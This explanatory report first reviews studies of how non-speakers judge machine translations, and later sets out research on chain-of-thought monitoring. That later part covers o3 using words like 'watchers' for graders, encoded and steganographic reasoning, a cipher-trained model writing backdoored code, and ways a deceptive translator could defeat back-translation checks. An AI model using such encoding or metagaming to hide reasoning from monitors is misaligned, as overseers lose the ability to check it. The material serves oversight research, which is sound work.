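The county reviewer can't read Burmese, but machine translators already exist for it, so she doesn't have to decode the page herself. Suppose she has an English notice she knows is sound and a machine's Burmese translation of it, and she must decide whether the translation can go out. Researchers have put people in this position and measured how often they decide correctly.

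In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) recruited 73 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations, and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. They then saw each pair again with one of four aids and decided again.

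The researchers created the errors by altering some human translations, for example by changing or dropping a word. Five bilingual people judged which translations were safe, and the final set had ten safe and ten unsafe ones, so guessing would be right half the time. Five of the safe translations contained a harmless slip, such as a spelling mistake. After the researchers excluded one participant who failed both attention checks, 72 remained, 18 for each aid.

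### Four aids for someone who reads no Spanish

The error highlights come from a model that estimates translation quality from the English and the Spanish. It colours possible errors in the Spanish, using different colours for minor, major and critical ones. If it finds none, the participant sees a message that the AI detected no errors.

The language model Llama-3 70B writes the explanation. It receives both texts and assesses the quality of the translation in one or two English sentences. It is not asked whether the translation should be shared.

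For the back-translation, Google Translate turns the Spanish back into English, and the participant compares the result with the original sentence.

The question-and-answer table uses back-translation. Llama-3 receives the English sentence and a list of its separate facts, and writes two or three questions about them. It answers each question once from the original English and once from the back-translation. The participant sees the two answers side by side, in orange if they match and in blue if they don't. For the sample sentence "Some patients have very mild symptoms, similar to a cold", one question is what kind of symptoms some patients have. If the Spanish had "severe" in place of "mild", the two answers would differ and appear in blue.

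| Aid | Right without the aid | Right with the aid | Right decisions turned wrong | Wrong decisions put right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 14.4% |
| Explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 19.2% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 18.9% |
| Question-and-answer table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 18.9% |

The last two columns show shares of all the decisions made with each aid. The improvement with error highlights could be due to chance, but the other three improvements were statistically significant. The table of questions did significantly better than the highlights and the explanation, but not significantly better than back-translation. The group that used the table also started with the highest score.

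### Why comparing worked better than a verdict

The explanation corrected as many wrong decisions as back-translation or the table did, but it performed worse overall because it also turned nearly twice as many right decisions into wrong ones.

Someone with a back-translation has two English texts and can judge for herself whether a difference between them matters. If translating back into English has produced an odd word, she can recognize it and discount it. Someone with an explanation cannot test it, so she is likely to follow it whether it is right or wrong. One participant wrote of the explanations, "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." The highlights were even less useful, because they marked Spanish words without giving their meaning.

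Participants didn't notice this difference. They rated the explanation, the back-translation and the table equally helpful, at 4.39 out of 5.

Part of the gap may come from the specific tools rather than the kind of help they gave. Llama-3 dates from 2024, and a stronger model would probably write more accurate explanations and mislead fewer people. The experiment tested each kind of help with only one tool, so it can't separate the two effects.

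### Why bad translations were harder to judge

Without an aid, participants were right about 73.3% of the safe translations but only 50.9% of the unsafe ones. They marked about 61% of all translations as safe, and this tendency to approve raises accuracy on safe translations and lowers it on unsafe ones.

The unsafe translations were also mostly correct. A typical one was a good translation with one word or phrase changed, so nearly everything a person checked would match. She could approve a good translation without finding anything, but she could reject an unsafe one only by finding the one difference that mattered.

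The comparing aids helped with both safe and unsafe translations, but participants were still right less often about the unsafe ones. With the table, they were right about 84.8% of the safe translations and 68.7% of the unsafe ones, and with back-translation about 80.5% and 62.2%. The explanation was the exception, with much closer figures of 70.9% and 68.1%. It apparently listed faults in good translations too, which made participants more suspicious of all the translations.

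Suppose the county reviewer did as well as the group with the table, and one in ten of her Burmese notices was unsafe. About 4% of the notices she approved would be unsafe, compared with 10% if she approved them all. Two-thirds of the notices she held back would be safe. She would probably do worse, because the participants worked with Spanish, which, unlike Burmese, shares an alphabet and many words with English. That similarity may be why they did better than guessing even without help.

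### How a back-translation can hide an error

A back-translation can match the original even when the first translation is wrong, because the second translation can undo the first one's mistakes. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, gives an example from Babelfish, an early online translator, which turned "tit for tat" into the Portuguese "melharuco para o tat". Babelfish had taken "tit" to be the bird and left "tat" untranslated, so the phrase meant nothing in Portuguese. Translating each piece back still gave "tit for tat".

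The same thing could happen to the heater notice. Suppose the English tells residents not to light the pilot until a technician has inspected the heater. "Pilot" here means the small flame that ignites the burner, but the translator picks the Burmese word for a person who flies aircraft, so the Burmese notice tells residents not to set fire to that person. The second translator correctly translates the word back into English as "pilot". The reviewer sees that the two English sentences are identical and approves the notice.

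A question-and-answer table would miss this error too. If the question is what residents must not light, the answer is "the pilot" both times, and it appears in orange. The table would also miss any false sentence the translator added, because its questions come from the English original.

Let $f$ be the translation into Burmese and $g$ the translation back. If the back-translation matches the original text $x$, then $g(f(x)) = x$, which shows only that $g$ reverses $f$ for this text. Applying the Rot13 cipher twice restores any English text, so it passes this test even though its output is not Burmese.

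Somers also tested whether round-trip translation can show which translator is best. He put four texts of about 100 sentences through five free online translators and back. On a standard measure of overlap with a human translation, the outward and round-trip scores had almost no correlation (−0.04). A second measure gave a correlation of 0.61, which he still considered too weak to be useful. A poor round trip is also weak evidence that the outward translation was poor. One perfectly acceptable Italian sentence came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

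Machine translators in 2005 often worked word by word, so translating their output back into the original language could easily reverse their mistakes and hide them. Modern systems use more context, which can hide errors in another way. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, notes that the system translating back can recover the content of the source and so make a wrong translation look right, for example by restoring a missing "not".

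The experiment by Ki and colleagues probably tested back-translation under easier conditions than an office would. The researchers introduced the errors through their edits and used Google Translate only to translate the text back, so it had no particular tendency to reverse those errors.

### Physicians checking discharge instructions

In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians saw 28 English sentences from emergency-department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese translation from Google Translate, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw the Chinese translated back into English, also by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality-estimation model, such as "the translation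 retains most of the meaning".

The main measure combined accuracy with confidence, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Quality labels raised the score from 11.2 to 19.6, while back-translation barely changed it, from 7.9 to 8.6.

Back-translation did much better than quality labels on the dangerous errors. When a sentence telling the patient how to take two antibiotics was mistranslated, 94% of physicians with back-translations withheld it, compared with 53% of those with quality labels. For a sentence about surgeons draining the patient's knee, the figures were 91% and 37%. But only 31% of physicians with back-translations caught a faulty warning to avoid ibuprofen and aspirin.

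The quality model was meant to predict overall quality, and a translation can be good overall but wrong about a dose. Bilingual physicians rated nine of the translations as posing at least a moderate clinical risk. The model gave two of these its top label and five its middle label. Physicians with quality labels did better on the good translations; those with back-translations were more inclined to withhold them.

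Which aid is better therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. For a notice about gas heaters, the reviewer might accept many false alarms to catch one dangerous error. For an order to evacuate within the hour, holding back a good translation could be just as dangerous. The physicians had less confidence in back-translation as a clinical tool, rating it 1.6 out of 5 against 2.6 for the quality labels, although it had helped them catch more of the errors most likely to hurt a patient.

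### Confidence without better translations

*Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 52 English speakers wrote messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, and a machine translated them into Czech or Estonian. They could reword the English until they were satisfied. Sometimes they saw a back-translation, sometimes other aids, and sometimes none.

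Back-translation raised the writers' confidence by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, but native speakers of Czech and Estonian who rated the translations found no significant improvement. Across all the messages, the writers' confidence had a correlation of only 0.14 with the quality of the translations.

This doesn't contradict the other experiments, because the writers were trying to improve translations, whereas the physicians only had to reject bad ones. The translations were also already good, averaging 4.19 out of 5, so there was little room for improvement. Back-translation did help in some cases. One writer's sentence about teaching a son English had come out in Czech as teaching him "Englishman", and adding the word "language" fixed it. But the result gives the county reviewer a reason not to treat her own confidence as evidence.

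### When there is no original to compare

If the AI system wrote the notice directly in Burmese, the reviewer has no English original. She can get an English translation of the Burmese, but she can check it only against her own knowledge of heaters.

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested people in this position at a language museum in Washington. The 452 participants helped a fictional Spanish-speaking visitor retrace her steps to find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish with English translations and, for each one, picked which of two photographs showed the place she meant. The first and last translations were correct, and the middle two contained errors.

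In one Spanish message, the visitor had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, which matched a picture of a decorated floor. The English translation was "Write letters and signs of many languages", which suggested a picture of a wall of sticky notes instead. Errors like this made people who knew little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but did not make them less confident.

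The 63 participants who knew no Spanish did not notice any type of error. They missed even clumsy English, such as "bristle instrument" for "stringed instrument", although English speakers had spotted such errors in an earlier check of the materials. People with some Spanish noticed the clumsy English but not the changes of meaning, and only those with good Spanish noticed both.

Xiao and colleagues concluded that people relied on bad translations mainly because they did not know what else to do, and less because they believed them. Participants who had lost points because of a misleading translation more often reported comparing the English with the Spanish, but this helped little without knowledge of Spanish. They also became less willing to use the translator again. The experimenters had told them after each choice whether it was right, but the county reviewer would get no such feedback.

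### Translators that are not trying to mislead

All these experiments assume that the translator and the aid make mistakes without trying to deceive anyone. Nobody chose the errors to get past a particular aid, and no aid had an incentive to conceal them.

If the reviewer suspects the AI system that wrote the Burmese notice, she can't rely on that system for the back-translation. It could write anything in Burmese and return the original English, so she would see a perfect match every time. Back-translation, which helped people more than any other aid in these studies, would then be the most misleading.

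A separate translator is safer, provided that it is honest and the first system can't influence it. Even then, a system that could predict which translator the overseer would use might look for wordings that show no problem once translated, as "pilot" did by accident. The accuracy figures above don't apply to that situation, because they measure how well people catch accidental errors.

### Models as judges in languages with little training data

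An office with thousands of notices would probably have a language model, rather than a person, judge the translations. The model can read Burmese to some extent, so it is better placed than the reviewer. But models learn a language from the text available in it, and some languages, which researchers call low-resource languages, have very little.

*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tests whether a model's verdict on an answer depends on the language the question and answer are written in. Fu and Liu gave five models the same questions and answers in 25 languages, up to 18 at a time, and asked the models whether each answer was correct. They measured agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if the verdicts are the same in every language and 0 if they agree no more than they would by chance. The average was about 0.3. Agreement was worst in low-resource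 languages such as Telugu, and neither larger models nor extra multilingual training reliably improved it.

A kappa of 0.3 is less bad than it sounds, because kappa discounts agreement expected by chance. Every answer in the test was correct, so a good judge would approve nearly all of them, and its verdicts in different languages would often agree by chance. GPT-3.5 approved 97.7% of the answers on a reading test, yet its kappa was only 0.14. These figures imply that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time, compared with about 95% expected by chance. The problem was more serious in mathematics, where GPT-4o approved 85% of the correct answers with a kappa of 0.24. Its verdict on the same answer therefore differed between two languages about one time in five.

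The study used only correct answers, so it measures how often judges reject good work but not how often they catch bad work, which was the harder task for people. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be more consistent.

Developers often don't know how good their model judges are in a given language because nobody has checked. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers that used model judges outside English or across several languages. In 23 of them, the researchers compared the judge with people or known answers in at least one language, but sometimes that language was English. One team built a model to judge dialogue in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese and checked it against human ratings only in English. Eight papers report no such check, and three of them used model judges on work in low-resource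 languages.

The review also describes studies that compared models directly with human judges. Watts and colleagues (2024) found that models agreed with people less when scoring answers in Bengali and Odia. Hada and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people where the human judges disagreed, especially in low-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A judge with this bias would be too lenient in cases where few people could correct it. None of the 33 papers covers an Indigenous American language, so they offer no evidence on how a model would have judged FEMA's Yup'ik pages.

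In a joint exercise, national AI safety institutes and government offices from several countries compared model judges with human annotators. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, 2026) recommends testing each judge with different models and with instructions in different wordings and languages. These tests can reveal an unstable judge but not one that makes the same mistake every time, so the office still needs somebody who reads the language to mark a sample.

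### Moderating posts that few of the staff can read

Social media platforms face the reviewer's problem on a far larger scale. EU law requires them to report their capacity to moderate content in each of the EU's 24 official languages, as DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) explains.

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* uses these reports to compare six platforms, with figures from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. According to The Media Leader, X had no moderators for the national languages of 16 million of its EU users (14%). LinkedIn had none for 8 million of its users (16%), and Snapchat had none for 7 million (7%). YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly all the EU's official languages.

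A language that has moderators can still have too few. Relative to the amount of content, the six platforms had fewer moderators for Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than for English. Hundreds of millions of people speak these languages, so the shortage can't be due to a lack of speakers to hire. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which covers reports by Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube from December 2024 to April 2025, also found very limited capacity in smaller languages.

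When a platform has no moderator who reads the language of a post, it can have a model judge the post or translate it for a moderator who reads only English. Like the museum visitors, that moderator relies on the translation, but the consequences of an error can be far worse than choosing the wrong photograph. Deng and colleagues recount that in 2017 Facebook's translation software turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", and Israeli police arrested him.

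Counts of moderators show who could have read a post, but not whether the decisions were right. Platforms published their first reports in a common format in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026). The format includes the accuracy of automated moderation in each language. To measure that accuracy properly, a platform needs people who can read a sample of the posts, and it has the fewest such people in the languages where it relies most on automation.

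## Written reasoning that is garbled, encoded or carries a hidden message

Most reasoning models write their chains of thought in English, so a monitor can usually read them. Korbak and colleagues attributed this to habits that models pick up from human writing. Later training can weaken those habits, and a monitor may then face gibberish, familiar words with private meanings, or ordinary-looking sentences that carry a hidden message.

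### Why the wording can drift

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding outcomes. On a maths problem, for example, the model writes out its reasoning and gives an answer, and a program checks only the answer. The score is the same whether the reasoning is clear, clumsy or half in Chinese. Training then makes everything the model wrote in a successful attempt more likely, including words that contributed nothing to the answer.

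Many developers also add a term that keeps the model close to its earlier self. Let $\pi$ be the model in training, $\pi_0$ the model before this stage, $R(a)$ the score of an answer $a$, and $\beta$ the weight on staying close. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(a)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, grows as the model produces text that the earlier model would rarely have written. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, notes that penalising this divergence may prevent dramatic changes of language but does not penalise a change in what familiar words mean. A sentence about "watchers" adds little to the divergence if the earlier model might have written it too, whatever the word now refers to.

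Schulz compares this drift to the way the languages of isolated human populations grow apart. Developers may also penalise long reasoning because it is expensive, which could push a model towards ever denser shorthand. But the model still has to write final answers that people understand, so it cannot abandon human language altogether, and keeping a second language just for reasoning would be inefficient.

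Shorthand in a model's reasoning is not always a sign of a new language. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model with a penalty for length and a reward for keeping to one language. In logic puzzles about animals, the model shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs". But models process text in units called tokens, and "Dog" is one token while "Dg" is two. One passage took 92 tokens in this shorthand and 89 with the words written out. Since the abbreviations saved no tokens, the model was probably imitating the notes people write in a hurry.

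Some models also slip into other languages partway through a sentence. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, so a bilingual reader or a dictionary would be enough to understand them. One model wrote a Chinese phrase that made no sense but sounded exactly like the phrase for "also don't know". People make the same mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, and the model presumably learned it from them.

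### "Vantage", "illusions" and "watchers"

The strangest published reasoning comes from OpenAI's 2025 models, especially o3. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) includes samples that o3 wrote before its safety training. In one, the model is deciding whether to break a rule against running code and writes "They can inspect vantage of conversation". A reader can guess that "vantage" means something like "the record", or ignore it. Another sample mentions "the final reward of this conversation (makes illusions)", where the words in brackets have no obvious meaning.

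Such words may serve no purpose. Outcome training reinforces whole attempts, so a meaningless habit can survive if it happens to appear in successful ones. o3 sometimes repeats a word several times in a row, which is hard to explain as a way to save effort. Other developers' models, some of them more capable than o3, write much more ordinary English, so strong reasoning evidently doesn't require this vocabulary. But those developers may have trained their models to be readable, as DeepSeek did, in which case we can learn little from them about what happens without such training. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an o3 sample and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

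OpenAI has better evidence of what a different set of words meant. Its researchers were studying "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its work will be graded or monitored instead of staying within the scenario it has been given. Early in this stage of o3's training, the model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training went on, it used them more, and increasingly to refer to graders or monitors outside the scenario. METR, which evaluates AI models, noticed that GPT-5 similarly used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

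These ordinary words are more dangerous to a monitor than "illusions" is. A monitor that reads "(makes illusions)" can at least detect that it doesn't understand the phrase. In a scenario about a guarded laboratory, it would take "watchers" to mean the guards and not notice the mistake, like an English speaker who misreads *Gift*, the German word for poison, on a bottle. OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to spot the terms. They could also compare many samples from successive stages of training, whereas a monitor checking one conversation has only that conversation.

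### A legibility score that depended on the server

For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) had a model grade the illegibility of reasoning from 14 other models, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. Jose reported that DeepSeek's R1 averaged 4.30 and that 29.4% of its reasoning traces scored above 7. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often mixed nonsense phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave perfectly coherent final answers. Claude models' reasoning was easier to read.

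Two findings seemed especially worrying for oversight. Reasoning became less legible as questions got harder, so monitoring might fail where overseers needed it most. When Jose cut the reasoning off where it became illegible, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggested that the models were using the text that monitors could not read.

R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers and sell access. Jose had used a provider called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, a 2026 research note, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated the R1 experiment with Jose's code but a different provider, Novita. Each provider's R1 answered the same 100 graduate-level science questions three times, without multiple-choice options, and GPT-4o graded the reasoning.

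| Provider | Average illegibility | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targon (Jose's data) | 4.3 | 36.6% | 23.1% | 40.3% |
| Novita (the re-run) | 2.3 | 40.5% | 30.8% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5. The three that scored 5 were repetitive or hard to follow, partly because of chemical notation, but not gibberish. Nostalgebraist thought the gibberish in Jose's data looked like "token soup", a jumble of unrelated words that a badly configured server can produce even when the model works properly.

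Many providers round a model's weights to save memory, which can damage its output, but as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita had rounded them to the same precision. Targon's answers were also less accurate than Novita's, which is stronger evidence against the explanation that Targon was running R1 properly and Novita was not.

The difference was even larger on the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible. Targon's R1 got 78% of these wrong, and Novita's got 48% wrong. This comparison exaggerates the gap because it selects questions where Targon happened to do badly. If garbled attempts tend to be wrong, two equally good providers would also show a gap. The figures for all 100 questions are a fairer test, and they still favour Novita.

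Jose replied that the re-run was convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He said he should have tested each provider's accuracy before relying on it. He had also heard that the grader gave inflated scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow, though he thought this was a smaller problem.

He still defends the idea that models get some use from text people cannot read. In a further experiment, he drew 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness. On many individual questions, though, the more legible attempts did clearly better or clearly worse. He also thought, without much confidence, that his results for the Qwen family, which includes QwQ, depended less on the provider.

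Jose and nostalgebraist disagree less than it first seemed. The re-run suggests that garbled reasoning is worse for the model than clear reasoning, and Jose accepts this. He argues that it may still be better than no reasoning. That would be a problem for an overseer, because the model would be getting something from the text that a monitor could not. His 53% result is relevant but doesn't settle the question, because cutting the reasoning short also removes any readable steps after the cut and leaves the model less room to reason.

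### When clear text skips the steps a weaker reader needs

A grader that looks for gibberish can give a perfect score to a reasoning trace containing only "The answer is 5". Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) give this example in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* to explain why they instead measured how much a strong model's reasoning helps a weaker model solve the same problem.

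The researchers collected 84,396 reasoning traces from 12 open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and the logic puzzles in US law school admission tests. They kept only problems that all 12 models had solved. They then gave two much smaller models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, the opening portion of a trace and had them continue it to an answer. They repeated this with longer portions until the small models had the whole trace.

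Let $\mu_T(x)$ be the small models' average accuracy after seeing the first $x$ per cent of the traces of a strong model $T$, and let $X$ be the set of points at which the researchers measured it. Their main score is the average over all those points:

$$\mathrm{FOTU}(T) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mu_T(x)$$

FOTU stands for "first-order transfer utility". Suppose small models reach 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of one strong model's reasoning. The strong model's score is the average, 55%. Another strong model's reasoning leaves them at 30% until the last line, which reveals the answer and takes them to the same 70%. That model scores 40%. Scoring models this way is close to measuring V-information for a very limited reader at every stage of the text.

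A model could raise this score by announcing the answer at the start, so Roytburg and colleagues measured how evenly the small models' first correct answers were spread along the trace. They also counted how often a further stretch of reasoning turned a right answer into a wrong one.

| Model | Accuracy | Rank for helping weaker models | Rank for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 10 | 4 |
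| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 | 11 |
| Magistral Small | 62% | 12 | 2 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 | 1 |

According to the abstract, the highest-performing models rank lowest on transfer utility. The detailed results are more mixed. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models and ranked tenth on transfer utility, but Kimi-K2 and R1, the next most accurate apart from a smaller GPT-OSS model, ranked first and third. The correlation between accuracy and FOTU was −0.35, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 models.

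The clearer pattern is that models that wrote more tended to help more. Gemma-3-12B wrote 686 tokens on average and OpenReasoning-32B wrote 5,716. Length was not the whole explanation, since the ranking stayed fairly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for it (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.73). A developer who penalises length to save money may therefore also remove steps that a cheap monitor needs.

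The two ways of measuring legibility gave very different results for R1, which looked like one of the least legible models in Jose's study but was among the most helpful in this one. Much of that difference probably comes from Jose's provider, but the measures could disagree even if both were flawless. A trace might contain some nonsense and then restate every step clearly, in which case a grader would mark it down but a weaker model could still follow it. A polished trace that skips the hard step would score well with the grader but be difficult for the weaker model to follow.

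An overseer usually also wants to know whether a monitor can catch a mistake or a deception. Transfer utility gave some indication of how well weak monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it was a weaker indicator when the reasoning depended on facts. Roytburg and colleagues also had to leave out GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, because those models' developers release only summaries of the reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot run this test on most of the strongest models.

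### A new language, a hidden message or alien concepts

Encoded reasoning, which a model can use but a monitor cannot interpret, is more serious than gibberish from a faulty server, which hides nothing. Schulz examines it to determine when a developer could base a safety case on chain-of-thought monitoring. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In his version, the developer would first show that the model cannot do the dangerous thing without writing out its reasoning, and then that a monitor would catch any written reasoning that made it possible. The second step fails if the model can encode what it writes.

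Schulz describes three forms that encoding could take, building on earlier classifications:

- In linguistic drift, the model develops its own language or way of expressing ideas. The letters and perhaps the words look familiar, but a reader cannot tell what they mean.
- In steganography, the text reads normally and carries a second meaning that an outsider doesn't see. The model appears to have exactly the thoughts one would expect.
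- In alien reasoning, the model hides nothing but relies on concepts that people do not have. Reading it would be like reading a proof in a very abstract branch of mathematics without the training.

A key would help an overseer read text that has undergone linguistic drift, but it would not help her understand alien reasoning, which she would need to be taught. If the text hides a message through steganography, she has no reason to look for a key, because she believes she has already understood the text.

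Real cases can fall between the three forms, though Schulz believes they cover every possibility. o3's use of "watchers" is a kind of linguistic drift, since the word has changed its meaning. The sentence still reads normally, as it would in steganography, but nothing suggests the model was trying to conceal anything.

Different pressures would probably lead to different forms. Schulz expects length penalties to favour drift, and very high capability to favour alien reasoning once human concepts start to hold a model back. Penalising reasoning that a monitor flags is a risky way to fix illegibility because it can encourage concealment, and he reports experiments in which this happened. One alternative is to have a separate model, which does not learn during training, paraphrase the reasoning before the main model continues. If the paraphraser cannot understand a private language, it will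 garble the content and the main model will do worse. Training therefore favours reasoning that is intelligible, at least to the paraphraser.

In October 2025, Schulz wrote that nobody had shown a model encoding its reasoning to a significant degree without being instructed or trained to. But the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, has since reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2 December 2026).

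### Recovering encoded reasoning from inside the network

If a model's reasoning is encoded, the numbers inside the network may still reveal what the reasoning is about. Fang and Marks tested this in December 2025, in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, by building a model that reasons in Rot13. Asking several open models to do so had not worked, so they took an open model's answers to about 85,500 prompts, converted the reasoning to Rot13, left the final answers in English, and trained the model to write this way.

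The test had 50 questions that each required two intermediate steps. One asked for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born, so the model had to identify Sally Ride, then California, then Sacramento. The model answered 72% of the questions correctly while reasoning in the cipher.

Fang and Marks then tried to recover the reasoning without using the key. A language model's final step converts the numbers from its last layer into a prediction of the next token. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies that step to the numbers from a middle layer instead. When the model was about to write an enciphered word, applying the technique to the middle-to-late layers often produced the same word in plain English. This worked best at layer 58.

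The researchers collected these words, removed repetitions and had a small language model turn them into readable paragraphs. A larger model then scored how similar the paragraphs were to the true reasoning. The reconstructions were best when the researchers kept only words that the network scored above a threshold. In one case the raw output included "need find out where Roosevelt was born", and the deciphered original was "I need to find out where Theodore Roosevelt was born".

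This shows that a model's internals can be readable even when its text is not. It is only weak evidence that the same holds for harder codes, partly because Rot13 is so easy to decode. Anyone who suspected a shifted alphabet could try all 25 shifts by hand, and would usually need only a few letters to identify the right one.

The way the model learned the cipher also made the task easier. Fang and Marks trained it on enciphered versions of its own English reasoning, using a method that leaves most of the network unchanged. The model may have kept forming English words internally and enciphered them only at the end. They acknowledge that a code arising from reinforcement learning could be more complex and might not map as neatly onto English. If the model used concepts alien to humans, the logit lens might find no English words for them.

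An overseer would also have no original to compare the result with. Fang and Marks had asked the small model that wrote the paragraphs to reconstruct a corrupted text, so it might add whatever made the text sensible, as a translator might put back a missing "not". They could check its work because they knew the cipher.

### Why no clean sample exists

Steganography is harder to study because the text looks normal. The traditional way to detect it is to compare a suspicious message with a large sample of innocent ones. For example, a photograph with pixels altered to carry a message may differ statistically from ordinary photographs.

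Anwar and colleagues explain why this approach fails for AI reasoning. To build a sample of innocent traces, an overseer would already have to know which traces are innocent, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. A sample from another model doesn't help much, because normal reasoning varies greatly between models and training methods. Even with a good sample, the overseer couldn't detect a perfectly concealed message, because it would be statistically identical to innocent text.

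Asking a model whether a trace looks suspicious has the same weakness. The model may flag o3's "illusions", which could be harmless noise, and miss a hidden message in a fluent paragraph.

Anthropic has tried to get around this by making its own comparison sample. It takes reasoning from a model trained with reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains one copy of the original base model on the unaltered reasoning and another on the paraphrases. If the first copy performs better, the exact wording may have carried something useful. As of April 2026, Anwar and colleagues knew of no other leading developer that had published a test for encoded reasoning.

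They point out that either result is hard to interpret. The test would miss real encoding if the paraphraser preserved the hidden content or the copies failed to learn the code. It would also make reasoning with no hidden content look encoded if the paraphraser dropped a legitimate step.

### The steganographic gap

Anwar and colleagues instead look at what readers can do with the text. They start from a standard puzzle in which two prisoners plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. The warden may find nothing odd in the letters, but a hidden plan helps the prisoners only if it eventually changes what they do. If a message helps its intended reader much more than an equally able outsider, it probably contains information the outsider cannot extract.

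They call the intended reader the receiver and the outsider the sentinel. When the question is whether a model is encoding its own reasoning, the same model writes the text and acts as the receiver. Let $I_{\mathrm{rec}}$ and $I_{\mathrm{sen}}$ be how much the text $Z$ improves the best average score each can reach on some task, which is the generalised V-information of the text for each of them. The steganographic gap is

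$$\Delta_{\mathrm{steg}}(Z) = I_{\mathrm{rec}} - I_{\mathrm{sen}}$$

and the normalised gap divides this by the receiver's gain:

$$\widetilde{\Delta}_{\mathrm{steg}}(Z) = \frac{I_{\mathrm{rec}} - I_{\mathrm{sen}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\mathrm{sen}}}{I_{\mathrm{rec}}}$$

Suppose both readers answer 40% of a set of questions correctly on their own. After reading a model's reasoning, the receiver gets 70% right and the sentinel 50%. The receiver has gained 30 points and the sentinel 10, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/30, or about 0.67, so the sentinel missed two thirds of the receiver's gain.

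In the experiments, the normalised gap was close to zero when the two readers were the same model, and it approached one as the sentinel's knowledge of the code decreased. The gap was more informative than a count of unknown code words. In the coin-flip experiment, it was 0.29 for a sentinel that knew two words of a four-word code and 0.70 for a sentinel that knew neither word of a two-word code, although both sentinels lacked two words.

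In a more realistic test, Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to reason in cipher while writing programs that contained a backdoor, a hidden fault triggered by one secret input. The readers had to work out the secret input from the reasoning. GPT-4.1's advantage over every sentinel grew as the number of enciphered training examples rose from 2,000 to 6,000.

Sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5, perhaps because they shared tendencies with the model that wrote the cipher. An overseer choosing a sentinel might therefore benefit from trying an earlier copy of the same model as well as the most capable model available.

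The gap also distinguishes a private code from a bias that any reader can pick up. In one version of the loan experiment, the model learned to write gloomy summaries for English applicants, who were always rejected in the data, and cheerful ones for Welsh applicants, who were always accepted. A sentinel with no special training correctly predicted about 88% of the decisions from the tone, as many as the model did. The gap was not positive, because any reader could pick up the signal. An overseer should still object to such summaries, but she could find the problem without having to decode them.

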